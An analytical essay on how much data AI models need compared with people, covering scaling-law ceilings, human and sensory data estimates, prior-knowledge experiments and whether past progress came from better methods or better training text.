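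A learner that weights every program consistent with the data, favouring shorter ones, needs little data. Suppose the data are an endless string of bits, and the shortest program that generates it is 1,000 bits long. All the programs together start with a total weight of at most 1, and the correct one has a weight of 2^(−1,000). Whenever the learner puts more than half its probability on the wrong bit, more than half of the remaining weight is eliminated when the next bit arrives. This can happen at most 1,000 times, because the correct program is never eliminated. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, show more generally that the probabilities the learner puts on the wrong symbol sum to at most K ln 2 over all steps, where K is the length of the shortest program in bits. For 1,000 bits that is about 693, plus a constant that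 depends on the programming language. They note that no learner could be expected to do better on such strings, since each new bit conveys at most one bit of information about the source.

The bound can be far too high when earlier data have revealed most of what there is to learn. Chernov and colleagues give the example of a complicated colour picture repeated forever. Describing the picture takes about 6 million bits, so the standard bound allows millions of errors, although any sensible learner would expect the same picture again after seeing it a few times. They prove a sharper bound that depends only on the information about the source that past observations haven't supplied, plus a small term for the number of observations. This is a theoretical version of a model trained on a lot of text learning a related task from a few examples.

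The guarantee is weaker for classification. Labelling films as colour or black-and-white takes only a simple rule, but the standard bound also includes the complexity of the films. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, prove a bound for the labels alone. If the rule is k bits long and runs within a fixed time limit, the sum of the squared errors grows only slightly faster than k³, however complex the films are. But the sum of the unsquared errors can keep growing for ever, though very slowly.

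No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, because it would have to consider every possible program, including ones that never stop. The bounds also limit only the total error, not when the errors occur, so they don't give D(p), the amount of data a learner needs to reach performance p. But they do establish that learning doesn't inherently require trillions of tokens. A language model needs that many because of its learning method and limited computation, unless what it has to learn is itself that complex.

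### The scaling law for language models

For the methods that developers actually use, the best guide is experiment. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from about 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the losses with a formula that has become standard:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

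where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with a perfect model and unlimited data, since nobody can predict text with certainty. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from having a model of limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having limited data. The exponents α and β determine how quickly these terms shrink.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found mistakes in the original fit. They reconstructed 240 of the results from the colours and positions of points in a published graph, and the formula fitted them poorly. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded the exponents too much, and their fitting program had stopped before finding the best values. The more precise original exponents are α = 0.339 and β = 0.285, and the corrected ones are α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. The corrected formula gives an optimal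 ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, which matches Chinchilla, the original study's main model, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens.

That recommendation is for compute-optimal training, which reaches the lowest loss for a given amount of computation. With a fixed budget, doubling the parameters means halving the tokens. At the best split, a 1% increase in either would reduce the loss by the same amount. In symbols,

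αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

### Patel's ceiling

Larger models learn more from each token, but *The data black hole at the center of AI*, by Patel, argues that increasing model size alone can't match human sample efficiency. Even a model with infinitely many parameters would still need about a tenth as much data as a compute-optimal model to reach the same loss.

The argument follows from the formula in three steps:

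1. At the compute-optimal point, the size term A/N^α equals β/α times the data term B/D^β. The two together are therefore (1 + β/α) × B/D^β.
2. With infinitely many parameters, the size term vanishes. To keep the loss the same, the data term can grow to (1 + β/α) times its old value.
3. The data term is proportional to 1/D^β, so the amount of data can fall by a factor of (1 + β/α)^(1/β).

This comes to about 8.5 with the original exponents and 7.1 with the corrected ones. Under the corrected formula, an infinitely large model could reach Chinchilla's loss with about 190 billion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion.

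Most of this gain comes early. A model with 20 times the compute-optimal number of parameters would need 4.1 to 4.5 times less data. The ceiling depends on how much data the original model was trained on relative to its size. Developers often train small models on far more text than is compute-optimal, because small models are cheaper to run. If a model was trained on ten times the optimal number of tokens for its size, the corrected formula gives a ceiling of about 29, partly because much of that text did little to improve such a small model.

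Patel adds that different constants wouldn't change the nature of the result. A, B and E do drop out of the calculation, but the exponents strongly affect the ceiling, which would be 1,024 if both exponents were 0.1.

### How far to trust the ceiling

Several groups have fitted the law to other experiments, and none of their exponents is that low. The more serious doubt is whether the formula is right when a model is very large for its data, since it assumes that model size and data affect the loss independently. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that this assumption causes errors of several percent in such cases. They raised the sum of the size and data terms to a power k:

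L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E.

On their own set of training runs, SK-Grid, the new formula reduced the average error in predicting the largest runs from 5.2% to 0.7%. Patel's argument still works with this formula. The condition for compute-optimal training is the same, and keeping the loss constant still means keeping the sum in brackets constant, so the ceiling is again (1 + β/α)^(1/β), but with different exponents.

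Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, fitted the original formula to another set of models. Together these fits give the following ceilings:

| Fit | α | β | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 0.339 | 0.285 | 8.5 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, corrected | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1 |
| Qin and colleagues | 0.283 | 0.435 | 8.5 |
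| Videau and colleagues, SK-Grid, original formula | 0.34 | 0.31 | 8.1 |
| Same runs, new formula | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.7 |
| Videau and colleagues, public Farseer runs, original formula | 0.27 | 0.24 | 14 |
| Same runs, new formula | 0.32 | 0.39 | 7.7 |

On both sets of runs, the formula that predicts better gives a lower ceiling, so Patel's figure is unlikely to be far too low for ordinary training.

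All these estimates involve a huge extrapolation, to an infinitely large model with zero tokens per parameter. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the original formula predicts less accurately the further it extrapolates to larger training runs. Besiroglu and colleagues found that it also did badly on the five runs with the fewest tokens per parameter (fewer than 0.4), and left those runs out of their main fit.

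The formula also describes models trained on each token only once. Qin and colleagues extended it to repeated text, using models of up to 600 million parameters, and found that the benefit of repetition levels off. By their fit, for a model of that size with 20 tokens per parameter, repetition can help at most as much as adding fresh text about four times the size of the original corpus. Even if that fivefold gain multiplied with a ceiling of 8.5, the total would be only about 40, and the benefit of repetition shrinks as models grow.

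The ceiling applies only along one training method's curve, so a different method could do much better. Under the corrected law, a method that halved B would cut the data needed by a factor of 6.7 at any model size. Cutting the data a thousandfold would require dividing B by 12.5, and cutting it a millionfold would require dividing B by about 157.

It is less clear whether new methods can also change the exponents. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found similar exponents for diffusion models and ordinary ones, although the best split between model size and data for diffusion used a smaller model and 2.2 to 6.7 times more data. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicted the data exponent from how fast the correlation between tokens in the text fades with distance and how much easier the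 next token becomes to predict as the context gets longer. The predictions closely matched experiments on two collections of text. If the exponent depends mainly on the language, better methods will have to work mostly by reducing B. But those experiments used only transformers, the standard architecture, so a very different kind of learner might have a different exponent.

### Does the size of the brain explain human efficiency?

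The main opposing view is that people learn efficiently largely because their brains are so big. The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, though some estimates are higher. Patel puts current frontier models at about 5 trillion parameters, so if a synapse is comparable to a parameter, the brain is about 20 times larger.

People who favour this explanation also point out that evolution and AI developers faced different limits. A developer has to divide a computation budget between parameters and tokens. An animal can't get more than a lifetime of experience, so it makes sense for its brain to be enormous relative to its data.

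The ceiling argument is a strong objection to this view if brains learn in roughly the way that language models do. In that case, a 20-fold size advantage would explain about a fourfold difference in data, and an infinite one would explain less than a tenfold difference, whereas Patel puts the human advantage at thousands to millions of times. The objection holds even if one synapse is equivalent to many parameters, because the ceiling already allows for infinitely many.

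Patel estimates that people encounter about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood. According to the corrected law, an infinitely large model trained once on that much text would do no better than a compute-optimal model with about 55 million parameters trained on 1.4 billion tokens. A model that small, about the size of the smallest in the original study, is far less capable than an adult. This extrapolation may well be wrong, since a person has only about two tokens per million synapses. But if it is, the scaling law also can't be used to show that a brain-sized language model would learn like a person.

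Brain size may still matter, because the argument holds the learning method fixed, and a method that learns much more from each example might need a very large network to work well. The law also measures loss on text. People are worse than language models at guessing the next token, so this loss doesn't directly measure their advantage in learning useful skills. Patel concludes that humans are on "a different scaling curve altogether", which seems right, but that curve could still depend heavily on size.

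The size explanation would be better supported if there were a training method whose data multiplier keeps rising as the model grows. Strongly regularized training is one candidate, since its loss falls more steeply with model size than the standard law predicts.

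## Comparisons between people and machines

Patel compares the words a person encounters while growing up with the text in a training corpus, and estimates that people learn thousands to millions of times more efficiently than language models. *The data black hole at the center of AI* assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day, that comes to about 210 million words over 18 years, which Patel rounds to 200 million tokens. At three quarters of a word per token, the total would be nearer 280 million, but the difference hardly matters at this scale. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Training on 10 trillion tokens uses 50,000 times as much text as Patel's figure for a person, and training on 200 trillion uses a million times as much.

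### Counting words

The token counts that developers publish are mostly towards the lower end of that range. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives 33 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger of its two models. *Motif 3* (2026) gives 12.5 trillion, but some of Motif's tokens span several words, so other developers' tokenizers would split the same text into more than 15 trillion tokens. Epoch AI, a research organisation, lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at 150 trillion.

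The human total varies too. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023), by the Stanford psychologist Frank, puts the gap at 10,000 to 100,000 times. Frank gives rough bounds for people instead of an average. Children surrounded by talk hear about a million words a month, and children in homes with little talk hear about 100,000. Someone who reads two or three books a week adds about 10 million words a year. The table compares these amounts with the training data for GPT-3 (2020), which Frank puts at 500 billion tokens, and for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

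| Person | Words so far | GPT-3's data, as a multiple | DeepSeek-V4-Pro's data, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 5, little talk at home | 6 million | 60,000 | 4 million |
| Age 5, a lot of talk | 60 million | 6,000 | 400,000 |
| Age 20, little talk, no reading | 30 million | 12,500 | 800,000 |
| Age 20, a lot of talk and reading | 400 million | 900 | 60,000 |

Frank points out that even the children who hear the least language can learn the rules of a new board game at school. So people seem to need no more than a few tens of millions of words to become generally competent.

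These ratios aren't data multipliers, because people and models don't end up equally good at the same tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro can write software and answer exam questions across far more subjects than any 20-year-old has studied. Some of its 33 trillion tokens were used to learn that range of subjects, and a model that only had to match one ordinary adult might need far fewer. The 20-year-old can also do plenty of things that models haven't learned from any amount of text.

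Frank points out that researchers usually give language models complex reasoning tasks but give children simple tasks with a lot of help, so some of the apparent difference may come from the tests. Frank still expects a gap if the tests are better matched, since adults pass most of the tests that researchers give to models. That argument is weaker now than it was in 2023, because the tests have become much harder. Entrants to the BabyLM competition take a more direct approach by training models on a child-sized amount of text.

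Children and language models also learn from different kinds of language. Adults simplify what they say to small children, talk about things in view, and respond to what the child does. A language model is trained on text that people wrote for other people, with no way to get a word explained during pre-training. Frank mentions TinyStories, a collection of machine-written stories with a small child's vocabulary, on which even very small models learned to write surprisingly well. This suggests that some of the gap comes from how difficult and varied ordinary training text is.

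### What the senses add

Word counts leave out the things children see, hear and touch. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in March 2024 that including these reverses the comparison. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he says a large model trains on about 10 trillion tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerve carries 20 megabytes a second, the child has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes alone, some 50 times as much as the model.

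The result depends heavily on the figure for the optic nerve. In *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006) showed films of natural scenes to guinea pig retinas and recorded from ganglion cells, the cells whose fibres form the optic nerve. Depending on its type, a cell sent 6 to 13 bits a second on average. A guinea pig's retina has about 100,000 of these cells, so the total is about 875,000 bits a second. A human retina has about ten times as many, so Live Science reported that its rate would be roughly 10 million bits, or about 1.2 megabytes, a second. On this basis, LeCun's figure of 20 megabytes a second is about eight times too high, even if both eyes count in full.

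LeCun has since lowered the figure for the child. *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes a later talk in which LeCun assumed one megabyte a second and got about 10¹⁴ bytes in four years. By then, LeCun's figure for a large model's training data had risen to about the same amount. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* (2026) reports the same comparison.

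The rate that Koch and colleagues measured can be used to estimate how much visual data a 12-year-old has received. If the two eyes together supply 1.2 times as much information as one, since they see mostly the same scene, the child receives 12 million bits a second. Over the 200 million or so seconds that a 12-year-old has been awake, that comes to 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits, or 300 terabytes. This is 4.5 times the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens, which take up 66 terabytes at two bytes each. The ratio rises to about 18 if the text is compressed to one bit per character, a common estimate of the information in English. But Koch and colleagues treated each cell as an independent channel, and neighbouring cells partly repeat one another, so the estimate counts some information more than once. A child also learns little from continuing to look at an unchanging scene.

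Patel's figure is far lower, at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens for all the senses from birth to adulthood. A total of 10 to 100 billion tokens would be about 26 to 260 per waking second, whereas 12 million bits a second would be 750,000 two-byte tokens. Patel doesn't explain the conversion, but representing each second of sight as one picture of a couple of hundred tokens would give a rate in that range. At the high end, an estimate discussed in *Data and “tokens” a 30 year old human “trains” on* was about 32,000 trillion tokens by age 30. One commenter objected that most visual data never get from the retina to the optic nerve.

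| Estimate of sensory data | Up to age | Two-byte tokens, or Patel's own count | As a multiple of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | 18 | tens to hundreds of billions | roughly 1/3,000 to 1/100 |
| LeCun, at 1 megabyte a second | 4 | 29 trillion | 0.9 |
| Rate from Koch and colleagues | 12 | 150 trillion | 4.5 |
| LeCun, at 20 megabytes a second | 4 | 580 trillion | 17 |
| Online estimate | 30 | 32,000 trillion | 960 |

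The highest of these estimates is about three million times the lowest, and very little of that difference comes from the difference in ages. The choice of unit can change the human total by more than the gap it is supposed to explain, so counting sensory data can't settle how efficient people are. A fair count would also have to include the images and video that many current models train on.

### Blind and deaf people

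Patel has a better reply, which holds whichever estimate is right. People who are blind or deaf may lack abilities that depend on the missing sense, but they have the same general intelligence as everyone else. LeCun's calculations and the 300-terabyte figure count only visual data. Someone blind from birth receives none of it and still learns to talk, reason and hold a job, so visual data can't be what makes human learning efficient.

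Deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens, according to Patel, and this is evidently enough to learn a language.

Sensory experience may still be important. A blind child can learn about shape and distance by touching things and moving around, and a deaf child can learn about them by sight. If the senses supply much the same information about objects and space, losing one may do little harm even though losing all of them would be disastrous. LeCun's broader claim is that intelligence needs some grounding in an environment, which could be simulated. The evidence from blind people is consistent with that claim, but it rules out the idea that the number of bytes matters. A modest amount of sensory experience, much of it from acting on things and seeing what happens, might still greatly reduce the amount of text a child needs.

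### Evolution as pre-training

Another common objection is that human learning doesn't start at birth. Evolution shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years, so perhaps a newborn resembles a model that has finished pre-training, and the 200 million words a child encounters are only the fine-tuning.

Patel answers that the genome is too small to hold a trained model. It takes up about 3 gigabytes, of which 1% to 2% codes for proteins, while a frontier model takes up terabytes. The 3-gigabyte figure allows a byte for each of the genome's 3 billion letters, but two bits are enough to encode four possible letters, so the true figure is about 750 megabytes. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters would fill about 1,000 times as much space, 800 gigabytes, even at half a byte each. The brain has 100 trillion synapses, so the genome has only one bit for every 17,000 of them and can't specify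 their strengths one by one. Most of what an adult's synapses store must therefore come from experience.

A small genome can still be a powerful prior. In the simple bound for learning from a list of candidate rules, each bit of correct prior knowledge saved about 14 examples at a 5% error rate. At that rate, ten megabytes, or 80 million bits, would save about a billion examples. Brains don't learn by crossing rules off a list, so the figure is only illustrative, but it shows that a few megabytes of the right information could replace an enormous amount of data without storing anything like a trained network.

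Patel thinks evolution supplied something like good training settings and loss functions (the measures of error that learning tries to reduce), and that the equivalent of training the parameters happens within a lifetime. Patel credits the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone with the idea that the loss functions were the more important discovery. In an animal, these would include drives such as hunger, pain, curiosity and the wish for company, which determine what it pays attention to and practises. Frank describes two further possibilities. Infants may be born with some core knowledge of objects, agents and events, or the brain's structure may make them acquire it very quickly. Either would probably consist of particular patterns of connections between brain regions, which a genome could encode compactly.

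If evolution gave people a better learning method, the human advantage is real and evolution explains it. An AI developer who found an equally good method could train a model on less data without repeating the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that led to it. The objection is stronger where evolution supplied knowledge of the world, because people then start with part of the answer. But evolution can't have supplied knowledge of programming or algebra, which are too recent, and it doesn't explain why pre-trained models still need so much data for each added skill.

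### Hiding what people already know

*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much people's prior knowledge helps them with a new task. The researchers built a simple browser game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, and takes a key to a door. They then changed how the game looked while keeping its layout, rules and shortest solution the same. In one version, plain coloured blocks replaced the key, door, spikes and monster. In another, similar blocks covered every position on the platforms, so players couldn't tell which ones were real objects.

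They recruited 120 people for each version through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person played only one version. The instructions mentioned only the arrow keys and the need to finish quickly, so players had to work out the goal themselves.

| Version | Average minutes | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
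| Plain blocks replace objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Background looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Misleading background, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Objects hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All the visual cues hidden together | 20 | 40 |

With everything hidden, people took about 11 times as long and wandered almost at random. Many said they could finish only by memorising the route. The 20-minute average may well understate the difficulty, because there was a 30-minute limit and so many people gave up that the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25.

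In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did. This shows that players of the original game inferred the goal from seeing a key and a door, before they had any feedback from the game.

Dubey and colleagues also checked whether hiding the cues had simply made the pictures harder to process. They trained a reinforcement-learning program on versions of a smaller game, because the main game was too hard for the programs of the time. The program, which had a built-in reward for exploring unfamiliar situations, did about as well as in the unaltered version when the game hid the objects' meanings, the objects themselves, or the clues to where it could walk and climb. But it needed nearly twice as many actions when similar things no longer looked alike. Its network was of a type that assumes a visual pattern means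 the same thing wherever it appears, so it shared one prior with people and did worse when the game no longer fit that prior.

Forty people finished the smaller game with about 3,000 key presses on average, and another forty needed about 6,500 when new textures hid the familiar cues. The program needed about 4 million in both cases. Hiding the cues therefore cut the human advantage from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold. If people slowed down 11-fold on the smaller game, as they did on the large one with all the cues hidden, they would still be about 120 times as efficient as the program.

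That remainder can't all be credited to a better way of learning. Even in the hardest version that the recruits played, things fell downwards, the left arrow moved the player left, and everyone knew that games have goals. Dubey and colleagues also made a version for themselves with reversed gravity and scrambled controls, and found it extremely hard even though they had played earlier versions hundreds of times. No experiment can remove everything an adult has learned since birth, so nobody knows how much of the advantage would remain without that knowledge. The program also used a learning method from 2017, and later methods need far fewer actions.

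Prior knowledge sometimes lowers people's scores. In another small game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, assumed that the princess was the goal, and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward because it found rewards hidden in the empty space.

The experiment is strong evidence that people learn new games quickly largely because the games resemble things they already know. This weakens any comparison between a person and a program that starts with no prior knowledge. It matters less for the word counts, because a person had to acquire most of those priors from somewhere, and a childhood contains far less language than a training corpus. Dubey and colleagues note that the priors that mattered most in the game are the ones infants show earliest. Babies have a basic notion of objects by about two months and group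 similar things at three to five months, but they don't reliably recognise individual objects until 18 to 24 months. This pattern fits the view that later learning builds on a few general assumptions that evolution supplied, or gave people a strong tendency to acquire.

### Learning to drive

A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, and LeCun and Patel use this as evidence that machines learn inefficiently. Waymo's driverless cars have covered about 200 million miles, and Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion with its supervised system. At an average of 30 miles an hour, those distances equal about 7 million and 330 million hours of driving.

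Patel puts the human advantage at three to four orders of magnitude, even after accounting for the usual objection that the teenager has already spent 16 years learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours, so the ratio is about 70 for Waymo's miles and 3,600 for Tesla's. Only the Tesla figure is in Patel's range, and neither company necessarily trains on every mile its cars drive.

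The two learners also face different standards. A new driver with 20 hours of practice is allowed on the road despite being much more likely to crash than an experienced one. A company running thousands of driverless cars has to do far better, and much of its data is needed for rare situations that a teenager may not meet for years. The teenager's 20 hours and the fleet's millions are therefore values of D(p) at different levels of p.

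Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, accepts that it is unfair to compare a person's 30 hours of driving practice with all of Waymo's data, so he proposes a comparison that gives the machine the same start. Any existing general learning algorithm would get 18 years of varied experience in virtual worlds, videos and books, then 30 hours of practice in a real car with a little instruction. Byrnes says that no known algorithm could then drive like a person. If one could, he argues, somebody would already have used it, because that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

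Hardware may be the main obstacle. The network that steers a car has to fit on the car's computer, and Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most about 32 billion parameters at half a byte each. A suitable algorithm might need a far bigger network, just as the brain's size may help people learn quickly. Byrnes rejects the idea that cost or hardware is the only obstacle. Nobody has shown a larger system learning this way in a simulator either, where it wouldn't have to fit in a car. But companies with huge fleets have had little reason to try, so the lack of a demonstration is better evidence about what today's methods can do than about how far they are from learning this way.

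Patel gives a similar example from robotics. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while AI systems still can't do complex, open-ended work with one after millions of hours of recorded demonstrations. The person already knows a lot about handling objects, and the difficulty is again that nobody has given a machine the same preparation.

### Why the gap can't show a trend

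People show that a physical learner can become generally competent with at most a few hundred million words. Solomonoff's theory implied that trillions of tokens weren't inherently necessary, but only for a learner with unlimited computation, whereas a brain runs on very little energy. The comparison therefore establishes that much better learning is possible. It can't show how much of people's advantage comes from the brain's learning method, its size, its inherited structure or the kind of experience it gets, because people differ from language models in all of these at once.

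The ratio of machine to human data is even less informative about whether AI has been improving. The human total stays the same from year to year, so the ratio changes only when developers change how much data they use. By Patel's count of human language, GPT-3 had about 1,800 times as much as a person and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 118,000 times as much. If the ratio measured efficiency, training methods would have become 66 times worse in six years. Epoch AI estimates that language datasets grow 3.7-fold a year. At that rate, the ratio would grow just as fast even if every new model used a somewhat better method than the last.

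A developer may train a model on more data than the model needed to reach a given level of ability. DeepSeek-V4-Pro can do a great deal that GPT-3 couldn't, and its developers might have matched GPT-3 with far fewer than 500 billion tokens. Whether they could have, and with how many fewer, depends on the quality of the newer training method and the newer text, which a comparison with people leaves out.

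## Whether past gains came from better methods or better data

To find out whether training methods have improved, researchers compare AI systems from different years, usually by how much computation each needed. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) gathered results for more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, a reduction of nearly threefold each year.

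### Estimates from released models

Ho and colleagues started from Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, which predicts loss from the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D. They replaced D with "effective data",

D_eff = D · e^(b(Y − Y₀)),

where Y is the year, Y₀ is a reference year and b is the yearly rate of improvement. If b is 0.7, a token in one year does the work of about two tokens from the year before. They treated N in the same way and looked for the rates that best fitted the published losses.

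Some later estimates are higher. Anson Ho reviewed them for Epoch AI in February 2026. His best guess was that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold a year, including gains from post-training, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into one scale of capability. It measures how much extra computation raises capability within families of models that share a training recipe, such as Llama 2, and attributes the remaining improvement to better algorithms. Its central estimate is a sixfold reduction in computation a year, but the estimate is fourfold when based on Llama 2 and twentyfold when based on Llama 3.1.

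A simpler approach is to pick a level of capability and measure how quickly the training computation needed to reach it falls. With so few models to compare, this can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training computation. If that rate continued for a year, the computation needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million.

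Ho and colleagues' fit has a different weakness. They assume that all developers in a given year have equally good methods and data. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows that this can bias the result in either direction. If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, the fit attributes some of the benefit of their methods to data and underestimates progress. If good methods let developers use less data, the fit overestimates progress. Whitfill simulated a world in which data efficiency improved by 45% a year. The estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between method quality and data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5.

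Some evidence suggests that the published figure is too high. In controlled experiments, the exponent β, which determines how quickly more data reduces loss, was about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' fit gave about 0.04. The rate of progress is calculated by dividing by this exponent, so Whitfill estimates, as a first pass, that the fit overstates the rate about ninefold. An apparent tripling each year would then be an improvement of about 13%. Ho and colleagues think the exponents differ because of the scale of the models in their data, and Whitfill agrees that the studies' results could differ for many other reasons.

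Even a perfect estimate of this kind would measure computation, and two very different changes could produce the same estimate. In Ho and colleagues' fit, most of the improvement was in effective data rather than effective model size. Effective data rises when a method learns more from the same text, which is a gain in sample efficiency, but also when developers choose better text, and Ho and colleagues say that their model can't separate the two. Anson Ho also calls the split between data and model size weak evidence, because small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed it. In image recognition, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) found that better algorithms had done more to make up for scarce computation than for scarce data.

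### More text and better text

Developers were also using far more text. OpenWebText, a public version of the collection behind GPT-2 (2019), has about 9 billion tokens. A year later, GPT-3 trained on 300 billion, drawn from a collection of roughly 500 billion. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B trained on 18 trillion in 2024. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion, about 3,700 times the size of OpenWebText, which is growth of 3.2 times a year. Ho and colleagues broke down the improvement between an early transformer from 2018 and GPT-3, attributing 57% to larger models, 36% to more data, and only about 7% to more efficient use of either.

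Beren Millidge, who has worked on training language models, argues that the quality of the training text has mattered even more than these figures suggest. Forecasters usually credit AI progress to computation and call whatever computation doesn't explain "algorithmic progress". Millidge thinks much of this remainder is progress in data. His main example is Qwen3, which performs far better than Llama 2 even though their architectures and training setups are practically identical. Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on huge amounts of machine-written mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions.

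Millidge compares this to the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores during the twentieth century. A child prepared for an exam since birth will score higher on it than an equally able child who grew up in the jungle, though the second child will know more about the jungle. Similarly, Llama 2 may well be better than Qwen3 at answering questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests models on those.

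The comparison is suggestive, but Qwen3 was also trained on more data, so some of its advantage comes from quantity. Millidge acknowledges relying more on experience than on detailed evidence, and sees signs that new architectures and optimizers (the procedures that adjust a model's weights) have begun to contribute more. Millidge proposed settling the question by training old and new model recipes on both old and new data, using the same amount of computation.

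### How quickly open models catch up

Patel offers indirect evidence for the same view in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. Epoch AI estimates that the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months. Patel argues that this would be surprising if progress came mostly from training tricks that outsiders can't see. But competitors can collect a closed model's answers through its public interface and train on them, a practice called distillation. To Patel, the rapid catching up therefore suggests that most progress comes from data.

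But training methods leak too. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that researchers talk to one another, change employers and reconstruct methods from public hints. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, o1. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which one company finds an advance and others reverse-engineer it. By their measure, open models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model and about five to six months to match the models that began the current era of AI agents.

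Distillation also seems to save too little computation to fully explain how companies catch up with frontier models. Epoch AI guesses that it lets a developer approach a frontier model's broad abilities with several times less computation, but many of the companies catching up have about ten times less. Epoch AI suggests that these companies' lag has stayed fairly constant because the gap in computation has too.

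Another problem is that distillation copies a model's skills regardless of how the model acquired them. If a company invented a method that needed a thousand times less data, its competitors could still train on the resulting model's answers. Their success would show that the answers were useful training data, but it wouldn't show that better data had made the original model good.

The four-month figure may also be misleading. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) objects that a single number doesn't show which abilities the models share. Cloutier and colleagues found that the open model Kimi K3 may outscore Anthropic's Fable 5 on their benchmarks, but they still prefer Fable for their own work. How quickly open models catch up is therefore weak evidence about whether methods or data matter more.

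### Swapping recipes and data

In September 2026, Patel and Han published an experiment like the one Millidge had proposed. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe and one public corpus. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The corpora ranged from OpenWebText, which contains web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, whose makers trained a classifier to select text likely to improve a model's performance.

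Patel and Han trained models from scratch on combinations of recipes and corpora, using five budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. For each combination and budget, they tried several model sizes to find the best balance between parameters and tokens. They used the same tokenizer throughout and tuned the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the weights. Because a model's loss depends on the test corpus, they scored the models with OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks.

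They then measured how much less computation a newer recipe or corpus needed to match the score of an older one. At the largest budget, the results were:

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Saving in computation | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| Newer corpus | 12.0 times | 1.51 times |
| Newer recipe | 3.7 times | 1.24 times |
| Both together | about 15 times | 1.57 times |

Better data therefore saved over three times as much computation as better recipes. Patel and Han also concluded that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent. When they trained all 49 combinations of recipe and corpus at the same budget, the sum of a recipe effect and a corpus effect explained 88% of the variation in scores.

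The savings don't multiply, even though they are independent in this sense. If they did, the total would be about 44 times instead of 15. One possible reason is that scores rise faster with computation on the newer corpus, so the same extra points from a better recipe save less computation. Another is that the newest combination reaches the 2019 score with fewer than 10¹⁸ operations, and newer recipes may help less at that scale.

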